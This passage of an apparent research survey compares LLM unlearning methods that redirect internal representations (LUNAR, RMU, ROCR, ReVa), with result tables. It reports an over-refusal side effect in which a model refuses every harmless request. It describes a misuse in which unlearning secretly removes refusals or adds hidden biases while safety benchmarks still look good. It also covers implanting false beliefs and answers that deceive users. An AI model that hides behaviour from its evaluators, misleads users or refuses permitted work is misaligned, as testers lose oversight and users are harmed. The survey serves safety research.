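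This rule selected layer 19 in Llama2-7B and layers 16 to 21 in four other models. It selects one layer for the whole forget set, although Kim and colleagues found that the best layer varies between questions.

### Results on contracts and authors

The table gives results for Llama2-7B. Refusal quality is the answers' similarity in meaning to good refusals.

| Method | PISTOL forget-ROUGE | PISTOL retain-ROUGE | PISTOL deviation score | PISTOL refusal quality | TOFU deviation score | TOFU refusal quality |
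|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.341 | 1.000 | 34.1 | 0.355 | 31.7 | 0.429 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.507 | 0.866 | 52.4 | 0.353 | 40.7 | 0.456 |
| NPO | 0.380 | 0.882 | 39.8 | 0.352 | 33.4 | 0.509 |
| RMU | 0.575 | 0.885 | 58.6 | 0.351 | 64.8 | 0.429 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.200 | 0.890 | 22.8 | 0.524 | 15.2 | 0.515 |
| LUNAR | 0.007 | 0.922 | 7.8 | 0.677 | 14.9 | 0.608 |

On the PISTOL contracts, LUNAR's answers contained almost none of the forgotten words. Nearly all of its 7.8 deviation score comes from lost accuracy on the contracts it was supposed to keep.

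On TOFU's invented authors, LUNAR barely beat preference training, but the score may understate the difference. Asked what kind of books the author Jaime Vasquez writes, the model with preference training replied, "They can't... they just can't write about that stuff." The LUNAR model apologised and explained that it had no access to information about Vasquez's work. The second answer is much better, but it repeats words from the question, which raises its forget-ROUGE and counts against it. On four other models, the next-best method's TOFU score was 1.4 to 1.8 times as high as LUNAR's (lower is better).

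The paper's headline claim of a 2.9 to 11.7 times improvement therefore needs qualification, because that range covers only the PISTOL results on three of the five models.

RMU did worst on both datasets. Shen and colleagues tried 25 combinations of its settings on Llama2-7B. The lowest forget-ROUGE was 0.08, but retain-ROUGE then fell to 0.51. RMU works best when the retain and forget sets are clearly different, which they are not when both consist of similar contracts. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the target, because RMU also acts at earlier layers and changes more weights.

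Measurements inside Llama2-7B suggest that LUNAR mainly changed the representations of the forget set. The average distance between old and new forget-set representations was zero at layer 18, 0.010 at layer 19 and 0.052 at the last layer. For the retain set, the distance never exceeded 0.001. Scores on five multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning changed by at most one percentage point.

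When Shen and colleagues made the models forget another contract after the first, LUNAR still suppressed the answers, but retain-ROUGE was 7 to 18 points lower than after a single round on four of the five models. Gradient ascent did far worse, with a retain-ROUGE of 0.145 on Llama2-7B compared with LUNAR's 0.848.

Kim and colleagues later ran LUNAR and found larger losses on a small model. After forgetting 10% of TOFU's authors, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.55 on retained and general knowledge with LUNAR, compared with 0.81 with their own method. LUNAR's results also varied between runs. When Llama-3.1-8B had to forget 5% of the authors, LUNAR's forget quality averaged 0.54 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

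### Why the retrained model guesses

The retrained model has a perfect retain-ROUGE on PISTOL, so its deviation score of 34.1 comes entirely from correct guesses about the contract left out of its training. The original Llama2-7B, before any training on contracts, doesn't guess about that contract and replies that it has no access to specific information about it. The retrained model is the same model after training on 19 other contracts, with 380 questions that each have a definite answer. This training apparently taught it to answer every time. Shen and colleagues note that models are often better at admitting ignorance before such fine-tuning than after it.

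LUNAR concludes that an unlearned model should imitate the original model's response to unfamiliar questions, not the retrained model's guesses. This changes what "never saw the data" means, because the retrained model has never seen the contract being unlearned, while the original model has never seen any of the contracts. Someone who wants to undo the effect of one document exactly has reason to prefer the retrained model as the target. For dangerous knowledge, declining to answer is safer, which is the main reason to accept LUNAR's low forget quality.

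### Declining to answer and making the answer unlikely

A model can decline to answer while still giving the true answer a high probability. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a control experiment. Its method, GUARD-IT, leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a separate text encoder to check whether a question resembles the forget set. If it does, GUARD-IT rotates the model's representation away from the forgotten content. In the control, the same check triggered an added instruction to refuse instead of the rotation.

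They scored forgetting by the probability the model still gave to the true answers, and a higher score means more forgetting. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors in TOFU, the instruction scored 0.13 and the rotation scored 0.68. At 5%, the scores were 0.14 and 0.63. The instruction therefore left the true answers almost as likely as before.

LUNAR has more effect than such an instruction, judging by how highly the model ranks the correct tokens. Shen and colleagues averaged 1/rank, so a model scores 1 if it always ranks the correct token first and 0.1 if it always ranks it tenth. In Gemma-7B, LUNAR scored 0.08 on the forgotten contract and 0.92 on the retained ones. The retrained model scored 0.61 on the contract it had never seen, presumably because much of an answer, such as the hyphens in a date, is predictable from its format.

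The correct token was still among the top 100 candidates 60% of the time for LUNAR, compared with 84.5% for the retrained model, so LUNAR's figure is weak evidence of remaining knowledge. A low rank is also only indirect evidence of forgetting, because a model about to write "I cannot determine" will rank any date low.

### From single facts to hazardous subjects

The models learned about the contracts and invented authors through fine-tuning, but a model learns about pathogens during its original training. Shen and colleagues therefore also made five models forget individual well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Forget-ROUGE was 0 in every model with either kind of reference prompt, and retain-ROUGE ranged from 0.86 to almost 1.

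This is closer to the case of dangerous knowledge, but a single fact is much narrower than a body of technical skill. LUNAR's standard form uses a single vector, which suits one contract better than a whole field of biology, because a broad forget set may be harder to describe with one average. Turani and colleagues point out that when a forget set covers many topics, the topics' directions can conflict and partly cancel in the average, so they group the set by topic and compute a vector for each group.

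### Treating the target as a free choice

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues applied meaningful targets to hazardous subjects. They observed that RMU seems to work by adding a long random vector to the representation. Their "controllable side effect hypothesis" is that a long vector representing a concept should hide the knowledge just as well, while also pushing the model towards that concept. If it is correct, a developer can choose a second behaviour when making a model forget.

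To find a concept vector, they collected two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, such as true and false answers to the same questions. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets' representations apart at layer 7 and used the classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, as the vector v. They then set one of two targets for the forget set:

adding the concept: target = h₀ + c·v

removing the concept: target = h₀ − c·(h₀·v)·v

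The first has the same form as LUNAR's target, except that the developer chooses the length c. The second removes the concept only when c = 1. For example, if h₀ = (3, 2) and v = (0, 1), setting c = 1 gives the target (3, 0). But the experiments used much larger values of c, such as 50 for truthfulness in Zephyr-7B. With c = 50, the target in this example is (3, −98), which points strongly against the concept, so "removing" is a misleading name for what the experiments did.

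Dang, Nguyen and colleagues used the WMDP training text on biology and cybersecurity as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. The table shows, in percentages, what happened when they added a concept. The last two columns compare the side behaviour after adding the concept vector with the side behaviour after adding a random vector.

| Concept and model | WMDP | MMLU | Side behaviour | With concept vector | With random vector |
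|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Zephyr-7B | 54.4 → 28.2 | 58.4 → 54.9 | TruthfulQA multiple-choice score | 47.0 → 53.6 | 47.0 → 47.2 |
| Positive sentiment, Zephyr-7B | 54.4 → 26.5 | 58.4 → 54.8 | Negative sentences labelled positive | 13.3 → 44.9 | 13.3 → 16.8 |
| Refusal, Llama-3-8B | 58.7 → 31.8 | 63.8 → 62.5 | Harmless requests refused | 3.8 → 100.0 | 3.8 → 4.8 |
| Vietnamese, Zephyr-7B | 54.4 → 25.5 | 58.4 → 51.4 | English texts continued with some Vietnamese | 0 → 62 | 0 → 0 |
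| Naming capitals, Zephyr-7B | 54.4 → 27.4 | 58.4 → 54.8 | Correct capital given without instructions | 24.6 → 69.0 | 24.6 → 11.2 |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The figure in the table is an average over two versions of its multiple-choice test. Zephyr-7B improved by 5.9 and 7.3 points on these, or 6.6 on average. Mistral-7B also gained 6.6 points, and its WMDP score fell from 55.7% to 25.0%. Pushing against truthfulness lowered Zephyr-7B's average by 14 points.

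The hypothesis holds well for these concepts, because the random vectors usually had little effect on the side behaviour. The evidence on truthfulness is less consistent than the averages suggest. When Dang, Nguyen and colleagues found the vector with 3% of their examples, the classifier was right 56% of the time, yet Zephyr-7B's open-ended answers improved on every measure of overlap with the reference answers. With 60% of the examples, the classifier was right 72% of the time, but two of the four measures fell. The open-ended gains may therefore reflect something other than greater truthfulness.

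How the vector is used in the target also matters. When the target was the truthfulness vector alone, as in RMU, Zephyr-7B gained an average of only 0.8 points on the multiple-choice tests. Replacing the original representation with a single fixed vector probably makes the model less able to combine the concept with the question.

### A side effect is also a loss of selectivity

The training shifts only the representations of texts about biology and cybersecurity, but the side behaviours appeared on film reviews, everyday requests and questions about misconceptions. The shift must therefore have spread to prompts outside the forget set.

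After being trained to redirect harmful knowledge towards refusal, Llama-3-8B refused every harmless request in the test, which would make it useless as an assistant, yet its MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points. LUNAR also redirects towards refusal, but it kept most of the model's accuracy on retained contracts. The retain sets may explain the difference. LUNAR's contained questions very similar to those in the forget set, while Llama-3-8B's contained Wikipedia articles, which include no requests to an assistant, so the training didn't penalise the model for refusing harmless requests. ReVa, a variant of RMU, also uses a refusal vector as its target.

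A meaningful target can still make the output more readable. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues had another language model compare answers for grammar and meaning. Models trained with concept vectors often wrote better text on WMDP questions than those trained with random vectors, but they wrote worse text on MMLU questions. The researchers suggest that a concept's direction overlaps with directions the model needs for ordinary subjects.

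### How the same control could be misused

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues warn that their methods could suppress a model's safety behaviour, make it less truthful or manipulate it in other ways. In their experiments, pushing against the refusal direction during unlearning reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B refused from 98.1% to 1.9%. The model's WMDP score also fell, from 58.7% to 38.4%, so it looked safer by the usual measure of hazardous knowledge.

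A tester might have noticed that change, because the MMLU score dropped by almost nine points. Other changes would be harder to detect. Zephyr-7B scored 24.6% on WMDP and 52.0% on MMLU after a vector for negative sentiment was added, compared with 25.1% and 52.7% after a random vector was added. But it recognised only 69.4% of positive sentences with the sentiment vector, compared with 93.5% with the random one, a bias that a tester could not have detected from the WMDP and MMLU scores alone.

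The researchers recommend that developers document the forget set, the retain set and the target concept, and have them reviewed before deployment. A dishonest developer can leave the concept out, so documentation only helps with careless choices. Outside testers would need to measure behaviours unrelated to the forget set, and they cannot test every concept. The experiments cover models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers do not claim that a developer could control every concept this way.

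### The model must already be able to decline

LUNAR finds a state that already leads a model to refuse and sends the representations of other questions there, rather than teaching the model to refuse. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has not been trained to follow instructions or admit ignorance may have no such state. Their questions about invented things help with models that lack safety training, but only if the model answers them by admitting that it does not know.

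The experiments with concept vectors show the same dependence. The refusal vector made Llama-3-8B refuse all harmless requests, but Zephyr-7B, which was initially less inclined to refuse harmful requests, refused only 37.5% of the harmless ones. A vector taken from prompts with five worked examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics from 10.1% to 47.2%. Zephyr-7B, which is much weaker at mathematics even with the examples in its prompt, improved only from 15.8% to 17.0%. A target seems to bring out an ability the model already has, and to do little where that ability is weak.

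Models that process images as well as text are a harder case because, according to *ASRU* (2026), they typically do not refuse on their own. *ASRU* first induces refusals with a LUNAR-style change to a single down-projection matrix, using the difference between two groups' average representations as the direction. This change is only a starting point for further training, but even it needs a direction that leads to refusal, so the model must already have some internal basis for declining.

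## Replacing dangerous content with something else, and whether the answer is honest

Redirecting a model towards a refusal works only if the model already has a way to decline. A developer can instead redirect a dangerous subject to a harmless one the model knows well, so it answers fluently but about the wrong subject. Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), a method from Ye and colleagues, makes a model treat one concept as another. In their main example, a model asked about the novelist Stephen King answers as if the question were about Donald Trump.

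Unlearning that works in one question format often fails in another. ROCR is meant to fix this problem, which its companion benchmark, ORT, measures. Questions can take any number of formats, but most questions about King contain his name. If the model no longer links that name to what it learned about King, the unlearning should hold in any format.

### How ROCR swaps one concept for another

ROCR builds on earlier research into how models recall facts about a person. As a model reads a name, attention gathers information about the person at the name's last token, and the MLP blocks then add related facts. Ye and colleagues change the down-projection matrix of these blocks in layers 4, 5 and 6. For each layer, the method has four steps:

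1. Run the model on five sentences containing King's name and record the input to the down-projection matrix at the name's last token. The average is the key vector, k.
2. Average the model's representations of King's name, do the same for Trump's, and subtract the first average from the second. The result, R, is the change needed to turn King into Trump. If the matrix used to turn k into v, it should now turn k into v + R, which is the redirection vector.
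3. Collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia entries and find the directions that none of them uses, known as the null space. Let P be the matrix that keeps the part of a key in the null space and removes the rest.
4. Add Δ to the down-projection matrix, where

Δ = R kᵀP (k kᵀP + I)⁻¹

This formula is the exact solution to a compromise. It minimises the squared distance between the new output and the redirection vector, plus the squared size of the change to the matrix. Because it uses only one key, it simplifies to

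Δ = R (Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²)

Multiplying by k shows that the output moves by R × ‖Pk‖² / (1 + ‖Pk‖²), which is always slightly less than R.

The simplest case has no null-space constraint, so Pk is k. The key (1, 2, 2) has a squared length of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so the output moves 9/(1 + 9), or nine tenths, of the way to the target. If King's representation is (2, 1) and Trump's is (12, 1), then R is (10, 0), and the update moves King's representation to (11, 1).

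Now suppose the Wikipedia keys use only the first two coordinates. The constraint reduces King's key to (0, 0, 2), which has a squared length of 4, so the output moves only four fifths of the way, to (10, 1). But the update has no effect on a Wikipedia key such as (3, 1, 0), because its inner product with (0, 0, 2) is zero. The redirection is weaker for names whose keys are more similar to those of ordinary text.

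Real text probably uses almost every direction a little. A developer would then have to ignore very small uses to find any null space, which would make the protection approximate.

The Wikipedia step takes most of the computation, but the developer does it only once per model. After that, each redirection took 21 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with up to 40 minutes for preference training (DPO).

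### Results on famous people

The table shows the average probability that Llama-3-8B gave to the right answer before and after ROCR. Ye and colleagues redirected the model's knowledge of 100 famous people, one person at a time.

| Format | Questions about the redirected person | Questions about retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 46.1% → 13.1% | 58.9% → 56.8% |
| Fill in the blank | 77.5% → 31.3% | 80.8% → 74.5% |
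| One character at a time | 42.5% → 30.3% | 43.6% → 42.8% |
| Multiple choice | 71.5% → 54.0% | 60.7% → 58.8% |

Retained knowledge fell most in the fill-in-the-blank format, by 7.8% of its original level. With each of the four other methods compared, it fell by at least 20% in that format.

ROCR's effect still depends on the question format, though less than the other methods' effects do. If each multiple-choice question had four options, ROCR removed only a little more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing on those questions. A model that fully mistook King for Trump should do much worse. Similarly, Mistral-7B's score fell from 64.0% to 26.3% on plain questions but only from 68.2% to 55.5% on multiple-choice questions.

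With the swap in place, the model named *The Art of the Deal* when asked for King's first published novel. It answered Queens when asked where King's family settled when he was 11, and described King as "later known as Donald Trump". When the target was Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, the model wrote about a "Stephen Cook". These answers do not reveal the facts about King, but they are false statements about real people, and most readers would notice that something was wrong.

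Redirection worked better with more famous targets. Of the four people Ye and colleagues tried, it was strongest with Trump and weakest with Augustin Chaho, an obscure writer, perhaps because a model has more knowledge of famous people to substitute for the original facts.

Ye and colleagues also tried replacing the dangerous concept with random noise instead of another concept, which worked slightly less well, and with a vector trained to make the model reply "Unfortunately I can't". The refusal version did better than standard ROCR on plain questions, but its results varied more between formats. Developers using ROCR can therefore choose whether the model gives a false answer or refuses.

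All of these tests involved famous people, not hazardous procedures. A person's name gives ROCR a specific token to act on. But a question about who wrote *Carrie* does not contain King's name, so the edit should have little effect while the model reads it. Most dangerous procedures are even harder to target, since someone can describe the steps or materials without using any particular term. Ye and colleagues also assumed an attacker who can ask questions in different formats but cannot access the model's weights.

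### Implanting false facts about dangerous subjects

Substitution is older than ROCR. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. According to *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026), this approach replaces the forgotten facts with plausible alternatives, but it usually relies on details specific to one narrow subject, so it does not extend naturally to a broad field such as the biology in WMDP.

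Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, applied substitution directly to dangerous subjects. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, then had a language model plan, write and revise many kinds of documents that presupposed the claim. They fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 40,000 of these documents. This training has the same aim as ROCR's substitutes, but it is not redirection in the strict sense because it does not set a target for the model's internal state.

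They implanted false information on four subjects: making ricin, making methamphetamine, making a Molotov cocktail, and breaking into a high-security biology laboratory. The fine-tuned models still refused direct requests. When an attack got past the refusals, the models almost always gave the false information. They gave it every time under a second attack, which had never broken the original model. The models' HarmBench safety score fell from 0.96 to 0.90, so the training seems to have weakened their refusals slightly. General capabilities stayed about the same, and training on false information about ricin and methamphetamine did not lower scores in college chemistry.

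In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly a model holds such false facts. They implanted 24 of them, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, including the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it still asserted the fact when challenged. They compared document training with AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly and is the source of ROCR's null-space constraint.

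Document training usually worked, while AlphaEdit usually did not. On practical tasks with plausible false facts, document training succeeded nearly 100% of the time and AlphaEdit about 25%, according to the summary in *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of October 2025*. Models trained on documents mostly kept their false beliefs even when told they had just learned something false. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim without its consequences. Slocum and colleagues did not test ROCR, which swaps a whole concept instead of a single statement, so AlphaEdit's failure doesn't show how thorough ROCR's swap is.

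False facts that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. This could be a problem for dangerous subjects, because a false chemical procedure has to be wrong enough to fail but plausible enough to fit everything else the model has learned about chemistry.

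O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report a negative result in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text about biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, then tried adding false documents on the same subjects. The false documents often raised the models' scores on questions about biological threats. A likely reason is that even a false document teaches a model which terms and ideas belong to a subject. The filtered models had little true knowledge to replace, so the result is weaker evidence about using false documents to overwrite what a model has already learned.

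### Should a model mislead an attacker?

The argument for false substitutes is that an attacker may not realize the attempt has failed. After a refusal, the attacker knows it failed and can reword the request. A convincing false answer may instead lead the attacker to stop asking, then lose time and money on a procedure that doesn't work. Wang and colleagues see this as protection for cases where someone has already bypassed a model's other safeguards.

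The benefit is largest if the attacker cannot tell that the answer is false. An attacker would recognize ROCR's mixture of King and Trump as false. The same is true of one of the false answers that Wang and colleagues published, which listed orange juice, baking soda and mint among the ingredients for a Molotov cocktail. A more careful substitute might deceive a beginner. An expert could detect it more easily, but would also need less help from the model.

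Attackers can also check a model's answers against other sources, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If the weights are public, attackers may be able to examine the model itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training models on false facts, including false claims about baking and a drug approval, leaves traces in the models' representations. Someone with both the original and altered models could look for these traces.

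The most direct objection is that the model also misleads harmless users. A nurse may need to know how a poison acts, and a researcher may need accurate information about a pathogen. With ROCR, anyone who asks about the redirected concept gets the false answer. Wang and colleagues' approach exposes fewer people because the model first refuses direct requests. But harmless questions on neighbouring subjects do not trigger a refusal, and false beliefs can affect the answers. The model that learned the wrong baking temperature also applied it to questions about bakery safety. A false belief about a toxin could similarly affect advice on handling the toxin or treating poisoning. The unchanged chemistry scores are reassuring, but Wang and colleagues describe their evidence on this point as preliminary.

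A fluent false answer can be dangerous. Gu and colleagues give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from sale because of severe risks to the heart. When asked about the drug, a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU made up a description. Believing such an answer could harm a patient, whereas a refusal would at least lead the patient to look elsewhere. A false procedure for making a weapon could also injure the person who follows it, or bystanders. The developer cannot check every false answer in advance, because the model makes up new ones as it responds. When the correct answer was King's nickname, "King of Horror", the ROCR model answered "King of Real Estates", which it had not been trained to say.

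Some people also object to making a model deceive anyone. Wang and colleagues point out that language models often express discomfort about being taught falsehoods, though it is unclear whether such statements reflect preferences that matter morally. They also worry that models that come to expect developers to alter their beliefs will trust humans less, even when the humans are telling the truth. They advise caution outside research and recommend that developers who use the technique in a widely available model tell both the model and the public.

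Publicly disclosing that some of a model's answers are false would partly defeat the purpose, because attackers would know to check them. But an attacker who can't tell which answers are false still has less reason to rely on any of them.

By contrast, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Editing as Unlearning* that a model should give a trustworthy refusal instead of random tokens or a misleading phrase. They use knowledge-editing methods to replace the unwanted fact with a refusal. They also have the model write its own refusal for each question, so that the reply mentions what the user asked about. When Llama2-7B had to forget 40 real-world facts, AlphaEdit, one of these methods, reduced ROUGE to 0.08 on the forget set and left it at 0.69 on the retain set. Before the edit, the model had scored 0.82. But on the invented contracts in PISTOL, the retain score was only 0.25, so AlphaEdit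 also destroyed most of the knowledge the model should have kept.

ROCR and AlphaEdit can both replace dangerous content with a refusal, so developers can use them without accepting false answers. For a public assistant, a refusal seems the better default, since most people who ask about a poison or a pathogen presumably mean no harm. False answers are easier to defend as a second layer that only people who get past the refusals will see.

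### A definition of honest unlearning

*Unlearners Can Lie* turns the objection to false answers into a testable standard. Gu and colleagues define honest unlearning by two conditions. The model should remain as useful and honest as before on the knowledge it retains. It should also have actually forgotten the knowledge it was meant to forget, admit that it cannot answer questions about it, and keep to that position when asked again.

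They count an answer about forgotten knowledge as dishonest if the model does any of the following:

- confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge
- makes up an explanation or a substitute
- admits uncertainty once, then abandons that position when the user rewords the question or asks a mild follow-up

By this standard, both ROCR's standard form and the Harry Potter method are dishonest by design.

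The definition of dishonesty covers more than ordinary lying. A model that confidently reconstructs a fact it was meant to forget gives a true answer, and its failure is that it did not forget. A model that makes up a description of Vioxx may have no accurate information left to withhold. The label "dishonest" is most useful for describing the effect on the user, who receives a confident answer with no sign that it is unreliable.

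### How the tests work

Gu and colleagues ran most of their tests on Zephyr-7B, with WMDP's biology texts as the forget set. They gave the model about 1,200 WMDP questions without the answer options and recorded how often it refused or expressed uncertainty. A program identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. According to a language model used as a judge, 87.6% of the answers the program flagged were refusals, and the program found 90.6% of all refusals.

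After each refusal, they then asked the model whether it was really sure that it did not know. The follow-up score is the share of refusals that the model kept to. Multiplying it by the original refusal rate gives the share of all questions that the model refused twice. For example, a model that refuses 60.9% of questions and keeps to 74.7% of those refusals has refused about 45% of all questions twice (0.609 × 0.747). The follow-up asks for "yes" or "no", and "yes" counts as keeping to the refusal, so a model that tends to answer "yes" to everything would score too high.

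A separate test uses multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A model might choose this option because it recognises that it doesn't know the answer, or because it avoids the other four. To tell these apart, Gu and colleagues replaced the option's text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. A model that understands the option should choose "I don't know" often and the weather sentence rarely.

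### Results for nine methods

The nine methods fall into three families.

| Family | Methods | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | IDK+AP | Knowledge remains behind the refusals |
| Scrambling the model's representations or predictions | RMU, BLUR, ME+GD | The model rarely admits that it cannot answer |
| Gradient ascent and related methods | GradDiff, GA+SAM, NPO, NPO+SAM, SimNPO | General abilities suffer, often severely |

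None of the nine met the standard. With IDK+AP, the model learned to refuse but could still use most of the knowledge to answer multiple-choice questions. On a second model, IDK+AP raised the refusal rate from 5.9% to 15.0%, while accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%. The model maintained only 35% of those refusals after the follow-up question. Zephyr-7B also became worse at following instructions, doing so on 26.6% of ordinary test questions after the training, down from 99.0%.

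RMU kept the model's general abilities but hardly ever led it to admit ignorance. The model refused 1.4% of the questions, or about 16 out of 1,200, and only about two of those refusals held after the follow-up. The refusal rate was 8.8% with BLUR, which trains in a similar way but protects retained knowledge more, and 3.6% with ME+GD, which makes the model's next-token predictions as uncertain as possible. Explicitly instructing the models to refuse when unsure did not raise these rates much.

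Gradient ascent methods did the most damage. Four of the five reduced the number of general-knowledge questions the model answered correctly from 1,591 to 53, and the model stopped following instructions. With the fifth, SimNPO, the model still answered 1,332 correctly.

Yet these damaged models chose "I don't know" more often than any others. The weather test showed that this was misleading. After NPO training, the second model chose "I don't know" 71.0% of the time and the sentence about the weather 71.1% of the time. When Gu and colleagues put the extra option in a random position on Zephyr-7B, the rates fell to 19.2% and 17.7%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The model had learned to avoid the first four answer letters. This also casts doubt on the earlier result from Reisizadeh and colleagues, whose NPO model chose a similar option more than 90% of the time.

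Gu and colleagues trace this behaviour to the loss. Gradient ascent raises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the original text. This quantity has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when p is 1% and 9.2 when p is 0.01%. Training can therefore keep increasing it by giving very high scores to a few unrelated tokens, which makes the model extremely confident in meaningless answers.

### How ReVa adds a refusal to RMU

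Gu and colleagues developed ReVa (Refusal-Vector Alignment) to give an RMU model a coherent way to decline. It has three steps:

1. Train the model with RMU.
2. Ask this model 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as the number of neurons in a particular man's brain, with an instruction to admit uncertainty. Record the representation at the last token before each answer and average the 20 results. This gives the refusal vector, r.
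3. Train the model again with RMU's loss, but with r in place of the random vector.

Gu and colleagues multiplied r by 0.8 and again used Wikipedia text as the retain set. Training only the down-projection matrix at layer 18 gave the best results. Unlike LUNAR, ReVa pulls all hazardous text towards the same point.

The table compares ReVa with ordinary refusal training applied to the same RMU model. The last row shows ReVa applied to BLUR.

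| Model | Refused once | Refused twice | MMLU | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 1.9% | 1.5% | 58.5 | 99.0% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 57.5 | 98.4% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 56.8 | 86.8% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 57.6 | 94.6% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | not reported | not reported |

Refusal training and ReVa produced about the same number of initial refusals, but ReVa's were much more stable. ReVa also trained faster, taking about 6 minutes compared with 211 for IDK+AP. The model gave 1,592 correct general-knowledge answers, almost the same number as before any unlearning, which suggests it did not start refusing ordinary factual questions.

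In a longer test with five rounds of reworded questions, ReVa's refusal rate still fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth. In multiple-choice questions, the ReVa model chose "I don't know" at most 7.2% of the time, less often than the RMU model did (8.8%). The refusal vector comes from written answers, and the behaviour it produces does not seem to extend to multiple-choice questions.

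### Why ReVa fails without RMU

Gu and colleagues also applied ReVa to the original model, skipping RMU. At the four layers they tested, the refusal rate was between 1.7% and 2.7%. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was about 64.5%, whereas the full method had reduced it from 64.7% to 30.6%. In these results, aligning the model with a refusal before scrambling its knowledge produced hardly any refusal, though Gu and colleagues conclude that doing so produces only a superficial one.

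One possible explanation is that RMU makes the second stage easier. It moves the representations of hazardous text to a region far from those of ordinary text. A single matrix at a later layer can then map everything in that region to the refusal state without changing the rest. In the original model, the representations of hazardous and harmless biology lie close together, and the strong penalty for changing those of retained text may prevent the matrix from moving one without the other. LUNAR worked without this step, but its forget set was a single contract or a group of invented authors, which is much easier to isolate than a field of biology.

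### "I don't know" and "I can't help with that"

A refusal can also be untrue. If a model's weights still hold the knowledge, "I don't know" is false, while "I can't help with that" makes no claim about what the model contains. Gu and colleagues call IDK+AP's refusals deceptive because they hide knowledge that remains in the model. But some of the refusals in IDK+AP's training data were statements that the model could not provide information about biological weapons, which accurately describes a model trained not to provide it.

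The same question applies to ReVa, because RMU may hide knowledge without removing it. Gu and colleagues did not test whether further training brings it back. Until a developer has good evidence that the knowledge is gone, having the model state what it will not do is easier to defend as honest than having it claim ignorance.

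## Separating harmful knowledge from useful knowledge

A developer who redirects knowledge has to decide which representations to move and at which layers. The forget and retain sets only partly determine this choice, because harmful and harmless texts share many words, and the same biology can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. The knowledge also spans many layers, and a model may represent different kinds of harmful knowledge differently.

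### Shared words that act as triggers

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a single forget-set term in a harmless question disrupts a model trained with RMU. It takes MMLU questions and replaces one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in WMDP's forget set. The original Zephyr-7B scored slightly higher on the altered questions (59.8%) than on the normal ones (58.4%), presumably because the virus was easy to rule out. The RMU version scored 56.8% on the normal questions but only 47.3% on the altered ones.

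They compare this failure to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger, such as a rare word, with some unwanted behaviour. The model then works normally until the trigger appears. RMU's forget term similarly pairs the tokens of the forget set with a random vector, so the model learns to link those words to the vector whether or not the request is dangerous. The trigger is unintentional, and it causes wrong or nonsensical answers without giving the model any new harmful ability.

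If the comparison is right, a longer target vector should make the trigger stronger. Accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as the researchers lengthened RMU's target vector. Later layers need longer target vectors, which is a reason to redirect at an early layer.

Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), changes only the retain term. That term normally pulls each retain-set representation towards its old value h₀. RNA changes the target to h₀ + δ, where δ is a small random vector drawn separately for each example. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B without and with the noise.

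| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the forget-set term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 → 29.8 | 56.8 → 56.9 | 47.3 → 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 → 30.0 | 56.7 → 56.4 | 43.3 → 56.6 |
| RMU variant with an added random vector | 28.4 → 29.6 | 56.6 → 57.1 | 48.8 → 56.4 |
| Preference training (DPO), one version | 25.9 → 29.2 | 53.5 → 53.0 | 24.9 → 56.0 |

The noise recovered most of the lost accuracy for Adaptive RMU but less than half of it for RMU. Preference training without noise reduced accuracy on the altered questions to chance, so the problem is not specific to redirection. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, helped RMU a little but made Adaptive RMU worse.

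The reason the noise helps is not obvious. If a developer adds it at the layer where RMU measures its loss, it cancels out on average, because δ is as likely to point one way as the other. The benefit would then have to come from making individual updates less precise. Huu-Tien and colleagues describe the effect as smoothing, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its representations.

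They also derive an approximate probability that a forget-set term does not increase the model's error at all:

1/2 − (1/π) × arctan(√(η/ν) / (1 + s))

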